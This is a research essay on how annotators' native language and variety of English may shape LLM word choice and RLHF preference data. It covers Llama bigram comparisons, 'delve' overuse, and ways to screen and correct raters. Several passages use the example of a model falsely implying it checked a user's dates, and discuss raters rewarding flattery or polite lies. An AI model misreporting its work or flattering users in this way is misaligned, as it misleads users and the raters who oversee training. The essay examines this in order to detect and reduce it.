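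Each model has a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, which has also gone through post-training on example answers and then on raters' preferences. Chooi had both versions of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B respond to two standard sets of prompts, and counted the pairs of adjacent words in their responses, such as "it is" or "of the". Chooi compared these counts with two corpora (collections of texts), one of about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and the other of about 7 million words of written American English.

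The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

P and Q are the shares of each word pair in the two collections, M is the average of P and Q, and the sums cover every word pair. The distance is 0 if both collections use every pair equally often, and 1 if they have no pairs in common. If both collections contained only the same two pairs, split 80% to 20% in one and 50% to 50% in the other, the distance would be about 0.27.

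Chooi subtracted each model's distance from Nigerian English from its distance from American English, then checked how post-training had changed the result. This is a difference-in-differences:

shift = (American distance − Nigerian distance) for the chat version − (American distance − Nigerian distance) for the base version

A positive shift means that the model moved toward Nigerian English relative to American English.

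| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The shift was +0.0033 for Llama 2 and −0.0016 for Llama 3.1. The chat version of each model was farther from both American and Nigerian English than its base version was. Llama 2's shift counts as a move toward Nigerian English only because its distance from American English grew twice as much (0.0066, against 0.0033 for Nigerian English).

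Chooi gives no margins of error. The models' output is partly random, so a second run would produce slightly different distances, and one run isn't enough to show whether a shift of 0.0033 is more than chance. Part of the change may also come from the models learning to carry out requests. When asked for a travel post about Hawaii, the base version of Llama 2 described what such a post should contain instead of writing one.

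A larger problem is that both base models were already closer to the Nigerian corpus, and the gap was more than four times the shift that Chooi attributes to annotators. Base models learn mostly from the internet, where American English predominates, as Chooi notes. The measure must therefore reflect something besides the variety of English, probably the subjects and kinds of text in each corpus. The Nigerian corpus's small size doesn't explain the gap, because a small corpus misses more of the rare word pairs and should appear farther from the models.

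### Contractions

To find the word pairs behind the result, Chooi multiplied how much more common each pair is in the Nigerian corpus than in the American one by how much more its use rose during post-training in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. Llama 2 had moved away from contractions and Llama 3.1 toward them. The top pairs on the Nigerian and Llama 2 side included "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as", while those on the American and Llama 3.1 side included "it's a", "it's not", "I was" and "and then".

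Chooi's explanation is that most Nigerians learn English at school, where teachers stress formality, and that formal English is a sign of education in Nigeria. However, a 2018 survey at one Nigerian college found that 87% of students used contractions in their writing. Chooi replies that researchers would hardly have surveyed contractions if they carried no stigma. Another objection is that post-training might make every model more formal. Chooi answers that Llama 3.1 became less formal. This is a fair reply, but Meta may have wanted a more relaxed tone by then.

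The lists also seem to reflect different kinds of writing. "I was" and "and then" are typical of stories, while "such as" and "should be" are typical of essays and reports. Chooi calls this a key limitation and found no Nigerian and American collections that covered the same kinds of text.

A person's writing can resemble a model's even if the person didn't influence the model. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes being asked to rewrite a proposal with "a more human touch". Olang' admits to using balanced sentences and frequent transitional phrases, as ChatGPT does. But a Kenyan who studied formal English and a model trained on a lot of formal writing could have learned those habits from similar texts.

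### Did annotators cause the shift?

Nobody outside the companies knows whether Nigerians worked on Llama 2. *Llama 2* mentions outside vendors without naming them. Chooi thinks it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, because many developers did and because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. That purchase came two years after Llama 2, so it is weak evidence about who trained the model. Even if Meta used Scale AI's Remotasks platform, Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access at the same time as Nigerians, and any of the three groups could have left the trace. Chooi suggests repeating the test with Kenyan and Philippine English, since the closure affected workers in Kenya but not in the Philippines.

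Meta also trained the two models differently. For Llama 2, annotators wrote 27,540 prompts with answers and made over a million comparisons. Meta mixed these comparisons with public datasets, the largest from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training with example answers that included text from Meta's latest models. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could edit it. Any of these differences could affect how often a model writes "it's".

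Meta found that examples from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality. This makes it plausible that the workforce affects a model's style, but the finding was about performance, and vendors may differ in their training and checks as well as in where their workers live.

The example answers matter because they can pass on a style without any difference in judgement. An annotator who writes "it is" in every example teaches the model to write "it is", even if the same annotator would never reject an answer for saying "it's". (Both of the sample answers printed in *Llama 2* contain contractions, although two examples prove little about the other 27,538.)

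Other models show how much example answers can matter. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", and gave the same prompts to versions of open models saved after each stage of training. Parikh then measured how unusual each model's answers were compared with the other models' answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the average fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after training on example answers, then only slightly further, to 2.15, after all the later stages, including preference training. When asked to pick any word, the base version never chose "serendipity", the version trained on examples chose it 14% of the time, and the final version chose it 2% of the time. One-word answers are not the same as style, and part of the first drop comes from learning to answer a question. Still, preference training is evidently not the only source of a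 model's favourite words.

Punctuation varies between models too. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured how often 12 models from five developers used em dashes, and treated the differences as a sign of how each developer fine-tunes its models. Two models can therefore differ in style for reasons unrelated to where their raters live.

### "Delve"

The best-known claim about annotators' English concerns the word "delve". A 2024 Guardian newsletter by Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT's use of the word came from annotators who spoke varieties such as Nigerian English, in which it was said to be more common. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024, probably because scientists were writing with ChatGPT.

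Chooi's counts appear to support this, but they rest on very few word pairs. Pairs containing "delve" were about four times as common in the Nigerian corpus as in the American one, but the Nigerian corpus contained only five, which could all have come from one or two writers. Post-training made these pairs about eight times as common in Llama 2's text and six times as common in Llama 3.1's, but the counts rose only from one to seven and from two to 12. One more pair in the text from Llama 2's base version would have cut its increase from eightfold to fourfold. "Delve" may have been used even fewer times than these counts suggest, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs.

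Llama 3.1's chat version also used "delve" more often than Llama 2's (49 pairs per million against 31). If Nigerian annotators were the main source of the word, Llama 3.1, which was supposedly trained without them, should have used it less. Chooi concludes that the word is too rare in these texts to settle the question.

Juzek and Ward looked for 21 overused words, including "delve", in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, so they could easily be too small to show a modest difference in how often a rare word is used.

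Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between versions of scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants preferred the version without "delve" when the word appeared in the first sentence, but had no significant preference on the other abstracts. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to include particular words in the abstracts, which may have made those versions worse.

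The overused words also change from model to model. In writing abstracts, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words and the later GPT-4o mini used it 23 times, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have reacted to publicity about overused words. A fixed feature of annotators' English would not explain these changes by itself.

### Whether raters prefer the overused words

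Even if models' use of "delve" did not come from Nigeria, raters might reward a certain kind of vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this in two steps. First, they had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the chat version's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had.

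Second, they had the chat model write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and scored each version by how many of these words it contained, giving more weight to the words that had increased most. They removed versions with notorious words such as "delve" and kept the 30 pairs of similar length that differed most in score. Then they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to choose the better abstract in each of 20 pairs.

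Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This result was significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats every rating as independent, and each person gave up to 20.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings by the same person, and report a highly significant result. However, the test they report compares the estimate of 52.4% with zero, when no preference would be 50%. Compared with 50%, the same figures give a z of about 1.5 (p ≈ 0.13), which is not significant. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

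A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, even though these pairs were chosen to differ as much as possible. Training can magnify small preferences, as seems to have happened with hedges. But this doesn't explain "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Participants chose the higher-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does.

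The experiment had no comparison group from the United States or Britain, so it can't show that people in the Global South like these words more than anyone else does. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is age, location, variety of English or the task itself. People who skim an unfamiliar abstract may take certain words as a sign of quality, whatever their first language.

Models also overuse certain words in languages other than English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini continue news sentences and compared the results with the original endings. In 24 of the 34 languages, the model overused verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight". No single variety of English can easily explain this directly, though Juzek notes that a model may carry preferences learned from English feedback into other languages.

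### From wording to judgement

At most, these studies suggest that the people who train a model may influence its style. They don't show that those people judge flattery or deception differently. For example, a model might say "I found no errors in your dates" without having checked them. A team of raters that writes "it is" and a team that writes "it's" might both reward that answer, or both notice the deception. Two teams that influence a model's wording in the same way could also disagree completely about the answer.

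A model that shows traces of a variety of English does not necessarily treat that variety favourably. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a standard and a Nigerian version. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and rewrote them toward other norms. In *Rejected Dialects*, 17 reward models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often when the texts were in African American Language than when they were in mainstream American English. The models also tended to give lower scores to African American Language versions produced by a translation program, but results for human-written texts were mixed. Both studies varied the English of the texts, not of the raters, so neither shows how speakers of those varieties would have judged the texts.

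Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment in which researchers train identical base models on the same example answers, then train each on the preferences of a different English-speaking population. Any difference between the resulting models could not come from annotators' own writing. To learn about flattery and deception, researchers would also need to have raters compare some answers that flatter or mislead.

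## Screening, training and statistical correction of raters

Developers who need ratings before that experiment is done can screen applicants, train the people they hire, redesign the task or correct the ratings afterwards. These remedies work best on severity and rater noise, which do the least damage when raters compare answers. They help less when raters misread an answer, and none of them can determine how much weight raters should give to honesty and politeness.

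### Screening

The simplest screen is a first-language filter. The crowdsourcing site Prolific offers one, and Srinivasan and Choi used it to find bilingual workers for *TyDIP*. A developer could use the same filter to hire only native English speakers. This would exclude some people who misread answers, but it would also exclude many who read well, and it would not screen out careless native speakers. Kavetska's results suggest that even a team of native speakers would not reliably notice faint praise.

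Srinivasan and Choi used a translation test, as well as agreement with their politeness model, to screen these workers. Fifteen people per language translated five requests into English, and the researchers compared each translation with Google Translate's, apparently to catch people who had copied it. Between 7 and 11 people passed both checks in each language, 89 out of 135 in all.

A translation test shows whether someone knows the words and grammar, but a translator can preserve an implication without noticing it. "The chapter titles are very well chosen" translates into Spanish almost word for word, and the Spanish reader still has to infer the criticism. Agreement with the model tested tone more directly, but only on clear cases.

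*MENLO* does not specify what its vendor's fluency certificate tested. The project's own experts also took practice tests, which went well beyond grammar to cover tone and other qualities, and had to retrain if they matched the researchers' ratings less than 80% of the time. But the examples were in English, even for experts who would rate Korean or Czech. Like Meta's tests for Llama 2, the practice tests also favoured people who already shared the researchers' taste.

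General English tests are still useful. O'Connell found that ordinary listening scores predict how well learners understand implied meanings, so such a test should exclude the people who have the most trouble with them. It won't identify fluent readers who take faint praise at face value. A few questions about what a short answer implies would identify these readers, provided that native speakers have to answer the questions too.

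### Training

In *Pragmatic Rater Training*, Tajeddin and Alemi had 50 non-native teachers score learners' refusals before and after a workshop, and compared their scores with those of 50 native teachers. Before the workshop, the non-native teachers were more lenient and disagreed widely. Afterwards, their scores were more consistent and closer to the native teachers' scores, but many of them were still outliers, and a few had become biased on particular items.

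The teachers scored answers to the same six situations before and after the workshop, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. A second group that scored them twice without a workshop would have shown how much practice contributed. The teachers may also have learned what native teachers expect without reading the refusals any differently. A teacher who has learned that a refusal needs a reason will mark down "I'd love to but I can't. You are dear to me" whether or not they notice that it is untrue.

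Other studies disagree about whether training reduces differences in severity between raters. Alemi and Tajeddin list three, published between 1995 and 2001, in which the differences persisted after training. But training reduced them in *Facet Variability in the Light of Rater Training in Measuring Oral Performance*, in which 20 raters scored 300 people's spoken English before training, just after it and long after it. This disagreement matters little for preference data, because a rater's general severity cancels out when they compare responses.

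Differences in interpretation matter more, and training may not remove all of them. Lowie, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validation of a Rating Scale through a Training Program*, found that training made raters of spoken English more consistent and less biased, and thought the remaining bias probably came from raters interpreting the scoring guide differently. A single workshop may also have only a limited effect, since raters of writing improve along a learning curve, much as people do when they learn a language, according to *How do raters learn to rate* (2023).

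Native raters may need training too. Alemi and Rezanejad concluded from their study of compliments that both the American and the Iranian teachers needed it.

### Changing the task

Clearer instructions can help raters agree about tone. In a pilot for *MENLO*, even the researchers struggled to agree whether answers suited the local culture. They then revised the prompts, built a new rating tool and split each quality into parts, so that a helpful tone, for example, meant following instructions and giving emotional support. The share of paired ratings that differed by no more than one point rose from 70% to 77% for tone, and from 75% to 82% for local tone.

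The improvement can't all be attributed to the new instructions, because the pilot covered five languages and the final dataset covered 47. Agreement on local tone rose in four of the five pilot languages but fell in Italian, from 79% to 71%. *MENLO* also tested AI judges with and without detailed scoring guides. The guides improved the judges' scores by an average of 4.3 points when the judges saw one answer at a time, but by only about one point when they saw two side by side. If human raters respond similarly, a guide will help them least with side-by-side comparisons, the format developers use most.

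Raters can agree about tone and still miss flattery. *MENLO* divides tone into eight parts, none of which is honesty. A rater who follows its instructions could reward "with a voice like yours they won't even notice" as emotional support. It would be safer to ask raters separately whether everything the answer states or implies is true, and whether it praises the work more than the work deserves. The developer could then decide how much each question should count, instead of leaving that to each rater. The questions would also alert raters to flattery they might otherwise miss.

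Raters could also explain an answer in their own words before they judge it. The researchers who built the 2013 English politeness dataset had workers paraphrase text to check that they were attentive to language. A rater has missed the point if they write "it is good" when asked what "The chapter titles are very well chosen" tells the novelist about the book. Markers should accept short paraphrases, because few of Mitchelson's native speakers spelled out the full implied meaning.

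A dictionary is little help with that sentence, because every word in it is familiar. It could do harm if it told raters that "might" is weaker than "may", a rule that Filipović's learners seem to have followed more strictly than native speakers do. Extra time is more likely to help, and paying by the hour would give slower readers less reason to rush.

Tiredness may also affect ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's condition during a session can distort preference data and carry over into the trained model. If reading in a second language is more tiring, non-native raters could misread more answers late in a shift. Comparing each person's early and late judgements of similar answers would show whether this happens.

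### Correcting scores

When raters give scores, a developer can estimate how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, did this for 1,394 of the participants in PRISM:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

The offset represents how generous the rater is overall, and the slope how far apart the rater puts answers that the reward model scores differently. A handful of ratings gives unreliable estimates of both, so Raj moved each estimate toward the average for all raters. The share of the rater's own estimate that remains is

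τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true differences between raters, and V is the error variance of one rater's estimate, which falls as that person rates more answers. With Raj's figures for the offset, the method keeps about half of the estimate for a rater with five ratings and about 90% for a rater with 46. If both seem to score 10 points below average, the method treats the first as about 5 points stricter than average and the second as about 9 points stricter.

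The correction reduced the typical error in predicting people's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. It didn't change how often the model correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred (68.3%), because adding a constant to two scores, or multiplying both by the same positive number, can't change which is higher. The method corrects for severity and differences in how raters use the scale, but if a rater scored a charming answer above a frank one, the corrected scores keep that order.

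Raj also tested whether six characteristics, including level of English, predicted people's slopes or offsets. Only gender had a significant effect, on the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. An equally large effect of English level would probably have been detected too. Native and fluent non-native speakers therefore seem to use the scale in much the same way, though PRISM included few people with weak English. The result is weaker evidence that the two groups have the same priorities, because the reward model learned from both and could fit each equally well even if one cared more about honesty and the other about politeness.

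Individual corrections can also disadvantage unusual raters. The method made predictions worse for 28% of people, and it pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly toward the average. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when their views matter to the decision.

### Modelling noise and groups

When raters compare responses, some models estimate how noisy each rater is and give less weight to the noisier ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that using a single number per rater assumes the rater is equally reliable in every context. A second-language reader may be very reliable on recipes but much less so on sarcasm. The review also describes models in which the number depends on the rater's background, such as demographic characteristics.

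Such a model can misclassify a difference in values as poor judgement. In the earlier example, Group 1 preferred the frank answer by a gap of 1, and Group 2 preferred the charming one by the same amount. If the developer assumes that everyone has the same values and differs only in sensitivity (β), and takes Group 1's gap as the true one, the best estimate of β for Group 2 is −1. The model then counts Group 2's preference for charm as a tendency to pick the worse answer.

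Training a separate reward model for each group avoids this mistake, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each model when one scores the frank answer higher and the other scores the charming answer higher.

### Repeating items and removing raters

Measuring rater noise with repeated items is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. PRISM happens to contain some repeats, and one participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

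Deciding what to do with inconsistent raters is harder. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed such raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored 150 prompts, 18.6% of the harmfulness verdicts changed. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers counted people as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of prompts. But some requests about privacy are more harmful than others, and a rater who notices this could look inconsistent.

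They then split the raters at the median by consistency and simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The two sets of changes add up to about 18.7%, so the effect of removing only the inconsistent raters seems to be nearer 11%. Even a random split would change some close verdicts. The 13-point difference in average scores is between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

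The less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful, so filtering for consistency also favored raters who saw more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Repeated ratings can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding. To find one, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether particular items work differently for different groups, and interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reached their judgements.

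### Whose judgement counts

Some people would treat any gap between native and non-native raters as an error to remove, on the grounds that a rater who has misunderstood an answer has not really judged it, so the rating contains no preference worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction for raters in general. They think developers may want to personalise a model when people's values differ, but should fix the questions when people interpret them differently.

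Those who take the opposing view point out that most people who use English learned it as a second language, that native raters also disagree with one another, and that someone has to choose the right answers to every comprehension test. Alemi and Tajeddin justify their native baseline by arguing that speakers in countries without a local variety of English depend on native norms. But they also cite a 2009 study by Ishihara and Tarone in which some second-language speakers deliberately resisted what they saw as native norms. If a rater's judgments differ for that reason, there is no misunderstanding for training to correct.

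The two views fit different cases, and much depends on whether something other than the raters' own norms can settle the question.

| What the rater does | What could settle it | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that the model checked the dates | The model checked nothing | Correct or discard the rating, whoever gave it |
| Takes a user's sarcastic "Wonderful, that fixed everything" literally | What the user meant | Correct it, with help from someone who knows the user's variety of English |
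| Reads "might" as a 27% chance | How the model uses the word and how its users read it | Keep the rating and have the model state its confidence more clearly |
| Finds "Kindly send the form by Friday" polite | Nothing outside the variety of English | Keep the rating and match raters to users |
| Prefers a warm excuse to a blunt truth | Nothing, unless the developer has a rule about honesty | State the rule and apply it to every rater |

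Majority opinion is a strong argument when the question is politeness. If most of a chatbot's users find a phrase courteous, an American's dislike of it is a poor reason to train the model to avoid it. But developers should check who their users are, because the share of non-native speakers among them may differ from the share among English speakers worldwide. Majority opinion also doesn't determine whether a statement is true. If 80% of users would wrongly believe that the model had checked the dates, the answer is more harmful because it misleads more people.

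Disagreement among native speakers is a good reason to test everyone rather than abandon testing. Asking all applicants whether the dates were checked doesn't favour any variety of English. *TyDIP*'s screen is harder to defend as neutral because it relied on a model of English politeness.

Even ratings based on a real misreading are good evidence of whether an answer is clear, though they are poor evidence of whether it is honest. If a third of raters miss the criticism in "The chapter titles are very well chosen", many novelists will probably miss it too, so a model meant to warn them should state the criticism openly. Removing such ratings entirely would teach the model to write for the most perceptive readers.

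*MENLO* offers a practical compromise on tone by treating American, British, Australian and Indian English as separate varieties and recruiting raters from the places where people speak them. A developer could do the same for politeness while holding every team to one standard of factual honesty. This would not settle how to judge an evasive answer meant kindly, which involves both politeness and honesty.

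### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would show native and non-native speakers the same pairs of answers and find out what they understood as well as what they chose. Each person could judge 40 pairs, ten of each kind:

- an accurate opinion of a short piece of writing, and the same opinion with undeserved praise added;
- an admission that the model hasn't checked something, and a true statement that implies it has;
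- a blunt truth and a polite lie in reply to the same request;
- a correct answer and one with a plain factual error, as a control.

To have a fair chance of noticing the problem, raters should read the piece of writing themselves and be able to open a record of what the model did, which would show that it checked nothing. The results in the studies of Iranian teachers depended on a few texts, so the researchers should draw the pairs from a large pool.

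Researchers should recruit both groups within the same countries, where native and non-native speakers are both common, such as Canada, Singapore and South Africa, and match them within each country on age, education and rating experience. Comparing native speakers from different countries would help show how culture and variety of English affect ratings. Everyone should take a reading test and a test of implied meaning before the experiment, because "native" and "fluent" are poor measures of skill.

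After each choice, raters would explain what the answer conveyed, in whichever language they write best, before answering a multiple-choice question such as "Did the model check the dates?" Raters would soon learn from these questions what to look for, so some should answer them only at the end. The researchers could then measure how much the questions change later choices.

To test whether non-native speakers choose differently because they misread the answers, a study can give a random half of each group, native and non-native, a note with every pair that explains what each answer implies and whether that is true. If misreading is the cause, the note should remove the difference between the groups. Comparing raters who understood the answers with raters who didn't would not be enough, because they may differ in other ways. The table gives invented results for three explanations.

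| Raters | Choose the honest answer, no note | Choose the honest answer, with note | Choose the correct answer in control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Non-native speakers who misread more | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Non-native speakers who give honesty less weight | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Non-native speakers who are noisier | 60% | 67% | 75% |

Without the note and the control pairs, the three non-native rows would look identical. Repeating at least 15 pairs in a second session a week or two later would also test for noise. Raters who give honesty less weight should mostly repeat their choices, while noisy raters should often change them.

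The experiment would need about 460 people, or 115 in each of the four combinations of language background and note, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the note closes a ten-point gap. This assumes that one person's choices resemble one another slightly (a correlation of 0.1). Separate estimates for each country would require more people. The researchers could also train one reward model on the native speakers' choices without notes and another on the non-native speakers', and test how each scores flattery in answers that neither group has seen.
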